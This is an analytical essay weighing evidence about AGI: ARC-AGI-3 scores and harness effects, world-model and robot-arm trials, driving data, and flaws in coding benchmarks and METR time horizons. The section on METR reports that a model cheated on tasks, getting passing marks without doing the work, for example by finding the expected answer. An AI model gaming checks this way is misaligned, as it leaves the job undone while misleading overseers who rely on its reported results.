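ARC-AGI-3 rewards players for learning quickly as well as for finishing. If people typically need h actions on a level and the machine needs a, its score for the level is

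S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

A machine that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. The paper's text gives the maximum as 115%, but its formula squares that cap too, which would allow 132%. Unfinished levels score zero, and testers stop a run once it has used five times the median number of human actions on a level. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game the weights rise from 1 to 5, so the last level is worth a third of the total, and a machine that finishes only the first three can't score above 40%.

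A very low total score is compatible with some success, as Opus's run on ka59 shows. The weights of the game's seven levels add up to 28, and the first level has a weight of 1, so clearing it at human speed earns about 3.6%. Opus scored 2.04%, which implies that it needed 37 actions to clear the first level where people needed about 28. A model that cleared the first level of every such game as efficiently as people do would still score less than 4% overall.

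The human figures come from 486 members of the public, who played candidate games at a testing centre in San Francisco. They received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they finished, and had one attempt at each game. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered only games that at least two of them finished. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline for a level was originally the second-best player's number of actions. In April 2026 ARC Prize changed it to the median among players who completed the level, because one lucky choice could distort the old standard.

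When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people finished each one. For the 25 public games, ARC Prize lists 342 attempts, of which 145 (42%) ended in a complete solution. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest. A forum critic, momom2, calls the contrast between "100%" for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose the measure to get the result. That is too harsh, because a test of what people can do and machines can't has to select tasks that people can do. But 100% describes a typical successful player on every level of every game, and the average tester did much worse.

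### From 0.5% to 99.9%

| Date in 2026 | Model | Conditions | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard harness | Semi-private | 0.50% (as rescored in April) |
| May | GPT-5.5 | Standard harness | Semi-private | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard harness | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard harness | Semi-private | 30.16% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own harness | Public | 38.3% |
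| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |

Opus 5 roughly quadrupled the previous record. The Decoder, a technology site, then reported OpenAI's claim that Sol could beat Opus 5 with two extra settings. The comparison was unfair to Opus 5 because OpenAI had changed the harness and used the public games, which are easier. With the standard harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

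A similar mistake spread when Astra came out. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the figures came from different harnesses. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for less than two months. Astra's lead over its closest rival, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, is unknown because, as the programmer Simon Willison pointed out, Fable 5 had no published score at the time.

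### Missing memory or missing ability

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the standard harness caused much of Sol's confusion. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh every time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A full grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, that limit leaves room for only about 42 grids.

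OpenAI kept the private reasoning from one move to the next and replaced the dropped messages with a summary, which it calls compaction. With these changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. In the game shown in OpenAI's video, no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first, but Sol solved all six with the new settings. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

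The Provider Adapter gives Astra the same two kinds of memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each amount of reasoning that the testers allowed:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

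The model is the same in both columns, so the gap between them can't come from an inability to learn the rules. Extra reasoning made a large difference in the standard harness and almost none in the adapter, perhaps because a model that remembers its conclusions doesn't have to work them out again. Oddly, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because it then did its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness kept. It also had little private reasoning to lose at that setting, yet the adapter still raised its score by more than 60 points, so the treatment of older history probably matters too.

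Better memory explains the gap between Astra's two scores, but Astra outperforms earlier models largely because it is more capable. With its reasoning preserved, Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier games, while Astra scored at least 96.7% on the harder ones at every setting. In May, the foundation gave an agent called OpenClaw memory and the ability to run code, and it scored 5.2% on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

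Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that some researchers attribute Astra's scores to heavy prompt optimisation. That criticism would apply to a harness containing advice about the games, such as the one researchers at Duke University built after studying three public games. Their harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game but left it at 0% on a third. ARC Prize says the adapter contains no such advice and only preserves and summarises what the model has already worked out.

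ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which leaves the model to decide what to write down. Choosing good notes is a skill, and a common harness is also the fairest way to compare companies. But no human tester forgot their reasoning between key presses, so the adapter gives a better comparison with people. It also better tests whether a model can simulate an unfamiliar world. The adapter supplies memory within a single game, which is much less than the lasting memory for which GPT-5 scored zero in the Hendrycks table.

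### What Astra wrote down

Astra's notes are the most direct evidence of how it played. It invented a shorthand for each game and used it to record objects, rules and plans. In one game it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", where P is the player's position and "empty" means the player is carrying nothing. In a game with adjustable mechanisms, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" to list three changes to make in order. Other notes matched each operation with the position of its control on the screen. The notes therefore contain a state, a transition rule and a plan, which are the parts of a simulation as defined earlier.

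In the adapter, at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, called this effectively human parity on the benchmark in a statement on OpenAI's launch page. Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, the foundation had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even when it solved a game. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 a game, while human testers cost about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

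Much cruder methods can also complete levels, which is the reason for counting actions. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program with no training and no language model. It explored systematically, keeping a map of the states it had visited, and in a typical run it solved 30 of the 52 levels in six preview games. A count of completed levels therefore can't show whether a player understands the rules or has tried nearly everything. Astra's low action counts are hard to explain by exhaustive search.

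In a separate trial, testers let Astra write and run code, and it built a different set of tools for each game. In tu93, a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find its way, then added one for combat, another for moving patrols, and a fourth to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. This is the kind of simulator written as code that the earlier discussion left open, and it includes a correction step. Human players had no such tools, so their results can't be compared with Astra's in this trial, but the trial counts against the claim that AI cannot write a working simulator for a new domain.

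Potapov argues that building compact world models outside the network in this way is not enough for AGI. His objection is somewhat persuasive if the network needs the tools. But Astra did not depend on code for its best official scores, and it had to infer the rules before it could write them down in any form.

### Testing the model apart from the goal

Winning a game is indirect evidence of a world model, as Opus's lucky first level in ka59 shows. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, separate learning from winning. In their procedure, WorldTest, the player first explores a world that has no goal or reward and can restart it at any time. It then faces a task in a changed version of that world. Their benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 grid worlds, including growing plants, sandcastles and the strategy game Nim, with three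 tasks for each:

- **Prediction.** The player watches a sequence with parts hidden and chooses the missing piece of the last frame from six options.
- **Change detection.** One of the rules changes during play, and the player has to identify the first moment at which it shows.
- **Planning.** The player has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without restarting.

A player who had only memorised a winning routine would fail at least some of these tasks. The procedure also matches the theorem about general agents more closely than an ARC game does, because the theorem requires success at many goals in one environment and an ARC game has only one kind of goal.

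Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online and tested five models from 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3. People did better than the models on all three kinds of task. They also explored differently. About one in eight of the distinct actions people tried was a restart, and after restarting they tended to repeat much of what they had done before, as one would to test a hypothesis. Claude never restarted in 31 of the 43 worlds. When something in the test contradicted the rules a model had inferred, the model often identified the conflict but still answered from the old rules.

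The size of the gap is less certain. The "human" score is the 80th percentile of 20 people's attempts at each problem, while each model had one attempt. Warrier and colleagues chose the 80th percentile because many online participants made little effort. On a problem marked right or wrong, the human side gets full marks if about five of the 20 people succeed. If all 20 guessed among the six options in the prediction task, the human side would still get full marks nearly a quarter of the time.

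They also suggest that scaling alone won't close the gap, because more expensive models did not do steadily better in 18 of the 43 worlds. This is weak evidence, since the five models came from four companies and a world counted among the 18 if even one model scored below a cheaper one. The observations about restarts and stubborn beliefs are more informative, but they describe models more than a year older than Astra.

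### Worlds the player cannot see

Potapov's other objection to ARC-AGI-3 is that players can see nearly the whole state on the screen, so they have to discover the rules but seldom have to remember a hidden part of the world. This is somewhat overstated, since the foundation says that imperfect information is natural in many of its games. Potapov proposed AGI Maze, the hidden mazes described earlier, in July 2026 because of this objection.

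Hidden state makes those mazes harder because a river can carry the player in an unknown direction. The player could then be in several places, and has to keep track of all of them until bumping into a wall rules some out. In the hardest mazes, the player may be able to reach the key only by entering a river at the right spot and then making an exact series of moves.

The lightweight models did well only on small maps, if at all. One light version of Gemini solved 79% of the simplest 3×3 mazes, where random movement solved 24%, and 39% of 4×4 mazes, where random movement solved 9%. On the 5×4 mazes with rivers and pits, it did no better than random movement. GPT-4o Mini usually did worse than random movement even on the smallest mazes.

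AGI Maze is so far a framework for building tests, with no agreed set of mazes. Potapov plans a private collection with unfamiliar objects whose effects the player may have to discover. This would combine hidden state with unknown rules like those in ARC-AGI-3. Astra came out after his paper. Its high scores in the adapter make it likely that better memory would help in the mazes too, but they don't show that Astra can reason well about several possible positions at once.

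### Small worlds and possible rehearsal

In ARC-AGI-3 games, the same action in the same state always has the same result, so one observation can be enough to learn a rule. AutumnBench includes 17 worlds that involve chance, but its grids are mostly 16×16 and have five or fewer types of object. All three tests also divide the world into cells and time into turns, so players don't have to handle the continuous motion of physical environments.

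A game can also be new to a model but similar to games it trained on. A company could generate thousands of games like those in the test, check solutions automatically and train the model on the successful attempts. The foundation believes something like this happened with its first two tests, intentionally or not. While solving an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct ARC mapping from numbers to colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the mapping nor ARC.

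The first ARC-AGI-3 games had been public for more than a year when Astra came out, which left time for the same kind of practice. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra doesn't cover whether this happened. The private games differ enough from the public ones that simple memorisation is unlikely to explain the 99.9% score. General practice at exploring grid games is harder to rule out, and it would help in the private games too. An ability gained this way would still be real, since people also get better at puzzle games by playing them, but the score would be a poorer guide to how Astra handles a situation that doesn't resemble a grid game.

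ARC Prize credits Astra with meaningful progress towards generalisation, but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". It said when it launched the benchmark that a saturated score would not prove that a system was AGI, because the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, while the real world is complex and open-ended. For its next benchmark, it is looking at ways to test open-ended innovation and whether AI can improve itself.

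## Test systems in the physical world

A kitchen or a busy road is continuous and noisy, unlike a grid game, which is why LeCun thinks success with text and code is a poor guide to general intelligence. In a February 2026 speech in India, covered in Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, he called language models a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence and pointed out that no robot can yet do what a cat can do. He granted that language models are strong where language supports reasoning, as in code, mathematics and law.

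### Why video is harder to predict than text

LeCun explains the difference between predicting text and predicting video in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google. A language model can't predict the next word with certainty, but its vocabulary is finite, so it can give every word a probability. A model can't do this for every possible video frame because there are too many. Even a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has about 10^24,082 possible versions. Much of the detail to be predicted is also missing from the input. If a camera turns towards an unseen corner of a room, no model can work out in advance what the wallpaper there looks like.

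This argument proves less than it seems to, because diffusion models, which LeCun describes in the same conversation, can produce plausible frames without writing out the probabilities. They learn to remove noise from a picture a little at a time. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, cite a test of GameNGen, a model that generates the video game Doom while someone plays it. Only 58 to 60% of people could tell its screenshots from real ones, which is close to chance.

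LeCun's stronger point is that a model that has to predict every leaf on a tree uses computation on details that don't matter for catching a ball.

### Bytes of text and bytes of sight

He also argues from quantity. In February he put all public text on the internet at about 10^14 bytes, roughly what a child takes in through the eyes in four years. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. Two optic nerves have about a million fibres each. If each fibre carries one byte a second, the total is

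57.6 million seconds × 2 million fibres × 1 byte ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes.

LeCun concludes that nobody can reach human-level intelligence by training on text alone.

In an earlier interview, excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, LeCun put the child's total at 10^15 bytes and the text at 2 × 10^13, a ratio of 50 to 1. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, reports that the higher figure assumed ten bytes per fibre per second. The estimate for the child has since fallen tenfold and the estimate for the text has risen fivefold, so the two are now about equal.

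Other ways of counting reverse the result. By some estimates, the optic nerves carry as little as one megabit a second, which gives the child about 7 × 10^12 bytes. *AI Learning Efficiency* counts words instead. It assumes that a child hears 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day, a deliberate overestimate, and still gets only 105 million words in four years.

| What one counts | Language model | Four-year-old | Who has more |
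|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes, LeCun's earlier figures | 2 × 10^13 | 10^15 | The child, by 50 times |
| Bytes, LeCun's 2026 figures | 10^14 | 10^14 | About equal |
| Bytes, at one megabit a second | 10^14 | 7 × 10^12 | The model, by 14 times |
| Words, for a model trained on 10^13 tokens | 7.5 × 10^12 | At most 10^8 | The model, by 70,000 times |

Neither the raw number of bytes that LeCun counts nor the number left after compression measures how much there is to learn. At his 2026 rate, a child who stares at a white wall for a minute takes in about 120 million bytes, as much as 120 long novels, and learns almost nothing. LeCun's answer, in Le's notes, is that a system needs redundancy to learn by predicting one part of its input from another. He has a point, since pure noise contains the most information per byte and offers nothing to learn. But redundancy alone is not enough, because a white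 wall is as redundant as an image can be.

A better test is to train a machine on video. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of it, over 60 times a four-year-old's waking life, and the model is nowhere near as capable as a four-year-old. Quantity of visual data is evidently not enough. Children also choose what to look at and act on it. LeCun himself describes eight-month-olds who repeatedly throw toys from a highchair to see whether everything falls. Nor do children start from nothing. Zidan and colleagues cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess is easier for machines than movement, because evolution spent so long refining movement. And children born blind learn to talk and reason without any visual data, though they have touch, hearing and movement.

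The comparison therefore supports only the claim that text leaves out a great deal about the physical world, and it doesn't show how much of that missing information a general intelligence needs.

### Predicting an abstract state

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which he proposed in 2022. It predicts a summary of the next observation instead of the observation itself. For a robot, training works as follows:

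1. An encoder turns the current camera frame into a list of numbers, z.
2. A predictor takes z and the robot's action a, and outputs a guess ẑ′ at the numbers for the next frame.
3. The encoder turns the actual next frame into its own list, z′.
4. Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference |ẑ′ − z′|.

This procedure doesn't require the model to produce pixels, so the encoder can drop what it can't predict. LeCun compares this with the gas law PV = nRT, which predicts the pressure of a gas without using the position of each molecule.

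Training can fail through what researchers call collapse, in which the encoder outputs the same numbers for every frame, so the predictor is always right and the model is useless. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, including LeCun, 2025) avoids this by taking the target z′ from a slowly updated copy of the encoder and not letting training adjust the target directly.

The design has a more serious weakness for planning, because some unpredictable things matter. A driver can't easily predict whether a child will run out from behind a parked van, but has to allow for the possibility. A predictor that gives a single answer can't represent an outcome as unlikely but possible. LeCun agrees that future systems should estimate how reliable their own predictions are. Wang and colleagues mention a version of JEPA that represents such uncertainty, but its developers have only analyzed it in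 theory and tested it on toy problems.

### What the robot arms did

Assran and colleagues turned V-JEPA 2 into a planner by freezing its encoder and training a new predictor on 62 hours of video of a robot arm and records of its movements. They then installed the model on arms in two laboratories absent from the training data. The robot receives a photograph of the goal. The model samples many possible action sequences, predicts where each would lead, keeps the ones that end closest to the goal, and samples new ones similar to those. After several rounds, the robot carries out the first action, takes a new image, and plans again. This is the planning algorithm described earlier, with closeness to the goal photograph as the value.

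The comparison system, Octo, had learned to imitate recorded demonstrations.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

The arm succeeded more often at picking up and placing a cup than at grasping one, even though placing a cup requires grasping it first. This is probably because of the help it got. For the longer task, Assran and colleagues showed the model three photographs in turn: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the finished scene. People had therefore already divided the job into stages. They had also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. With 20 attempts per figure, the 80% success rate could plausibly be anything from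 56% to 94%.

The same trials allow a test of LeCun's view that predicting pixels is the wrong approach. In one laboratory, the researchers also planned the robot's actions with Cosmos, an Nvidia video generator that they had adapted to the same robot data. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, against 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never completed a pick-and-place. This supports LeCun's view, although V-JEPA 2's developers ran the comparison and, as far as they knew, nobody had used Cosmos to control a robot before. Even at 16 seconds per action, V-JEPA 2 takes about five minutes to plan the 18 actions of a pick-and-place.

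A newer model does without the intermediate photographs. In *RoboJEPA*, a Meta paper dated 8 October, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors with up to 8 billion adjustable settings on 23 collections of data from 12 kinds of robot. A real robot arm then had to reach the state shown in a goal image, given only that image. They also ran two systems that turn written instructions into movements, π0-FAST and π0.5.

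| Successful attempts | Grasp | Lift an object | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion settings | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion settings | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0-FAST | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | 5% | 0% | 53% |

The 27% is a better measure than V-JEPA 2's 80% of how well a model plans the whole job itself, so the fall doesn't mean that the technology got worse. On that job, π0.5 did about twice as well as the larger RoboJEPA, but it couldn't follow an instruction to lift something, possibly because the word "lift" is rare in its robot data. Zholus and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly, since the goals and the training differed. Still, the table doesn't show that LeCun's architecture has overtaken its rivals.

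### Whether more computation will be enough

RoboJEPA's more important result may be that its errors fall predictably with computation. Zholus and colleagues fit the formula

L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, L is the error when the model predicts nine steps ahead, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited computation. The curve fitted to models with up to 2 billion settings closely predicted the errors of the larger models.

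In simulated kitchens, models learned simpler movements before harder ones. They could move the arm to a position after about 10^20 operations and move it while holding an object after 3 × 10^20. They learned to reach around an obstacle between 10^21 and 10^22, and to push an object towards a target from about 10^22. The pushing test was lenient, since any movement towards the target counted. The largest run used just under 10^23 operations.

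In the formula, E is the error that would remain however much computation was added, and on real-robot data it is about 0.218. Increasing computation from 10^22 to 10^23 operations reduces the error from roughly 0.23 to 0.22. Zholus and colleagues conclude that the model is close to saturation with its current data and training method.

That limit can change, however. The first models were trained to predict only two steps ahead, and on the obstacle task small ones often beat large ones. When the researchers trained the models to predict ten steps ahead from their own earlier predictions, E fell and larger models did better. The taxi model had also improved with practice at coping with its own errors. But robot data is much scarcer than text. RoboJEPA had 6,692 hours of recorded action, less than half the time a four-year-old has spent awake.

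### From a bench to a household

A child can clear a dinner table after seeing someone do it once, and LeCun uses household robots as an example of what AI still can't do. The arm trials suggest why such chores are hard. If a robot moves each object correctly 80% of the time, it has an 11% chance of clearing ten objects without a mistake. At a 27% success rate per object, the chance is about two in a million.

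If the robot notices each failure and can try up to three times, a success rate of 80% per attempt rises to 99.2% per object and 92% for the whole table. Retrying works for a plastic cup but not for a full glass, which can spill or break on the first failure. Zholus and colleagues had the impression, from watching the models, that larger ones recovered from mistakes more reliably.

A home also adds difficulties that the trials left out. In the trials, the robot arms worked at a bench with a few objects, and someone had prepared a picture of the finished job. A robot told to "tidy the kitchen" would have no such picture. On this evidence, LeCun's remark about the cat still holds for learned world models, which can guide a robot through simple actions in new places but not through an unfamiliar chore from start to finish.

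### Video that looks right

Another line of research builds models that generate video in response to a user's actions. Google DeepMind's first Genie learned from unlabelled internet videos to produce playable two-dimensional worlds. The company released only technical reports or blog posts for Genie 2 and Genie 3, so Wang and colleagues exclude them from their counts. Another system, Matrix-Game, reaches about 40 frames a second. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) announces a model that produces up to a minute of high-resolution video while the user steers the camera.

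Moving a camera is easier than changing the world, though. The model has to keep a room consistent from a new angle, but it doesn't have to know what happens when someone pulls the tablecloth. Wang and colleagues, who reviewed 200 papers up to June 2026, list the failures that recur in generated worlds:

- objects appear or vanish for no reason;
- the layout of a scene drifts over time;
- collisions and contact look physically wrong;
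- the same action has different effects on different occasions.

They attribute these failures to the models learning the pattern of images in the training data rather than the laws that produced them. Similarly, in the Kepler experiment, a model could predict orbits almost perfectly without learning gravity.

A model's output can therefore look right even when the model is wrong, and a screenshot test like GameNGen's can't detect the error. Some newer benchmarks change a cause and check whether the video changes as it should, which is closer to testing a transition rule.

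Wang and colleagues also found that only 6 of 163 systems let a user look up the state of an object or a physical quantity while the simulation runs. This is a serious fault in a tool for engineers, who need to know quantities such as the force on a joint, but it is weaker evidence about intelligence. Othello-GPT had no such display either, and researchers still found a representation of the board inside it. People would also fail much of this standard, because nobody can read exact forces from their imagination or imagine a scene exactly the same way twice. A world model for AGI has to be good enough to act on, which is a lower standard than a certified simulator has to meet.

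### LeCun's own company

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs to build world models. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* notes that the company had no product or research results when it raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said that it was starting with fundamental research, unlike start-ups that release a product within three months (Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*).

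By September, AMI was still in a "research and building phase", according to Michael Rabbat, its head of world models and a co-author of *V-JEPA 2*. He did not discuss its product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. The published robot results for LeCun's architecture come from Meta, so AMI's funding is a sign of investors' confidence in him rather than further evidence that he is right.

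### What driving can show

Machines have done more in LeCun's other example, driving. He says cars had automatic emergency braking within a few years of the breakthrough in image recognition, and he credits this braking with a 40% reduction in frontal collisions. The study in his endnotes covers only rear-end crashes and braking systems that work at low speed. Braking for an obstacle is a reflex, so it needs little simulation. Driverless taxis are a harder case because they have to predict what other road users will do.

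It is easy to read too much into a good safety record, because three separate questions are involved:

- **Safety per mile.** A fair comparison uses human drivers on the same kinds of road. Deaths are so rare that the numbers take a long time to build up. If people have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet needs about 300 million miles without one before its operator can be 95% confident that it does better.
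- **Area served.** A company chooses its cities, roads and weather. A low crash rate there doesn't show how the cars would do on an unmapped mountain road in snow.
- **Human assistance.** Suppose a fleet has one injury crash per million miles, half the human rate, but remote staff help a car every 1,000 miles. They then step in 1,000 times for every crash, and the record belongs to the cars and the staff together.

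A fleet that did well on all three would refute the claim that machines cannot act reliably in a continuous, noisy world. It would not refute LeCun's argument about language models if its driving system was specialised, just as MuZero's skill at Go did not show general intelligence. It would not refute his point about learning either. A teenager learns to drive with a few dozen hours of practice, so a system that needs millions of miles learns much less efficiently.

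### Whether AGI needs physical skill

LeCun's target, which he calls "advanced machine intelligence", is the kind of intelligence found in people and animals, so it includes physical competence. He says current systems don't come close to it in understanding the physical world or in planning. OpenAI's charter, read literally, also includes physical work. By either standard, recent progress looks overstated. An AI system may write excellent software, but the best learned planners still fail at most attempts to move an object from one place to another when given only a picture of the desired result.

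Other definitions of AGI leave out physical ability. The Forecasting Research Institute excludes physical jobs, and the ten abilities in the Hendrycks table include sight and hearing but not movement. This is reasonable if AGI means matching people at intellectual work, since a completely paralysed physicist is still generally intelligent. Under these definitions, a system could count as AGI even if it controlled a robot clumsily.

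But the physicist can still imagine a glass falling off a table. Physical understanding is different from physical skill, and a good deal of desk work depends on understanding, such as designing a hinge, planning an operation or judging whether a warehouse layout will work. LeCun's argument counts against AGI in this narrower sense only if language models fail at such tasks because they lack physical understanding. Robot trials can't show whether this is so, because they test understanding and control of the arm together. If AGI need not include physical skill, the robots' failures provide little evidence about the distance left, and the evidence has to come from how well AI does the intellectual work.

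## Compare test scores with real work

Most evidence about how well AI does intellectual work comes from benchmarks. A high score can mislead if the model was trained on the answers, the marking was wrong, the model cheated, or the test contained only tasks that a computer can mark. How much to discount a score depends on which of these faults it has.

### Leaked answers and faulty marking

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software problems from real open-source projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, then writes a code change, called a patch, to fix it. Automated tests check whether the patch works.

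In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and concluded that it no longer measured coding ability well. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and leaked answers raise scores. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores.

Together, the two faults make a very high score suspicious. About 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, have faulty tests, and a good patch can fail a test written for one particular solution. A model that solved every problem correctly without having seen any answers might therefore score as little as 84%. The easiest way to pass a faulty test is to have seen the solution it was written for.

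A patch can pass sound tests and still be unusable. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that software maintainers rejected half of the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests, because of poor code quality or broken conventions. At that rate, a model that scores 80% produces a patch the project would accept for about 40% of the problems. But maintainers also reject work by human programmers, so halving the score exaggerates how far models are behind people.

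### How a time horizon is fitted

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, reports a different kind of result. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The first version used 170 software and research tasks that take people between two seconds and eight hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* outlines the method, which works as follows:

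1. Estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, by timing people where possible.
2. Have the model attempt the tasks, and record how often it succeeds at each.
3. Fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
4. Read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80%.

The curve can be written in terms of odds:

odds of success = (h / t)^β

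Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Success at 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, METR measured a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 4 hours. Taking 16 hours as the value, β is 1, which gives these lengths:

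| Required success rate | Odds | Task length |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 64 hours |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 4 hours |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 51 minutes |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 10 minutes |

The 80% figure is so much lower because success declines gradually with task length. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for a model, so it fails some short ones and completes some long ones. Error accumulation alone would have a similar effect. At a steady error rate, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 5 hours.

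Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate doesn't address reliability at all, and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. The last two rows of the table are indeed extrapolations, and at 99% a single faulty task in a hundred could determine the result. The 50% horizon is a poor guide to what anyone should trust a model to do unsupervised, but it is still useful for comparing models, because the curve is easiest to estimate where successes and failures are about equally common.

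Measurements of the best models are very uncertain. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. Opus had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so there were few failures to show where its limit lay. The human completion times are also uncertain, because when METR (2026) revised the test in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

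### When the model cheats

In June 2026, METR gave three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The figures differ because METR used different ways of counting attempts in which the model cheated, meaning that it got a passing mark without doing the task as intended, for example by finding the expected answer. The horizon is longer when those attempts count as successes than when they count as failures. METR did not consider its estimates robust.

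Which figure to use depends on the question. The lowest figure is the right one for comparing test scores with real work, because it counts cheated attempts as failures, and a cheated attempt leaves the job undone. Someone who wants to know what a model is capable of can't be sure how to count a cheated attempt, since the model might also have been able to do the task honestly.

### Tasks that a computer can mark

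Even an honest score on a faultless test covers only the tasks its designers chose. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from ordinary work. A computer can score every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. None involves working or competing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize a single mistake. Lee adds that goals at work often change during a project, and that people may disagree about whether the result is good.

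Limiting a benchmark to tasks that a computer can mark matters more for AI than for a human exam. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts. This works best when a computer can check success automatically, as in coding and mathematics. The benchmark therefore tests the kinds of work that training has improved most.

On 20 November, METR tried to widen the sample by adding much longer tasks and some that call for judgment (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on the longer tasks, recent models including GPT-6 Astra can do what takes a person about a working week.

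Models did worse on the judgment tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR did see some progress in designing evaluations, rating models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". But designing evaluations is METR's speciality, so it applied an expert's standard, which many capable professionals would probably also fail to meet.

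### Success rates inside OpenAI

AI companies can also study the work their own staff give to AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, analysed sessions in which the company's researchers used coding agents, AI systems that write and run code to complete a task. Another agent judged whether each attempt had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Over the previous six months, someone had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

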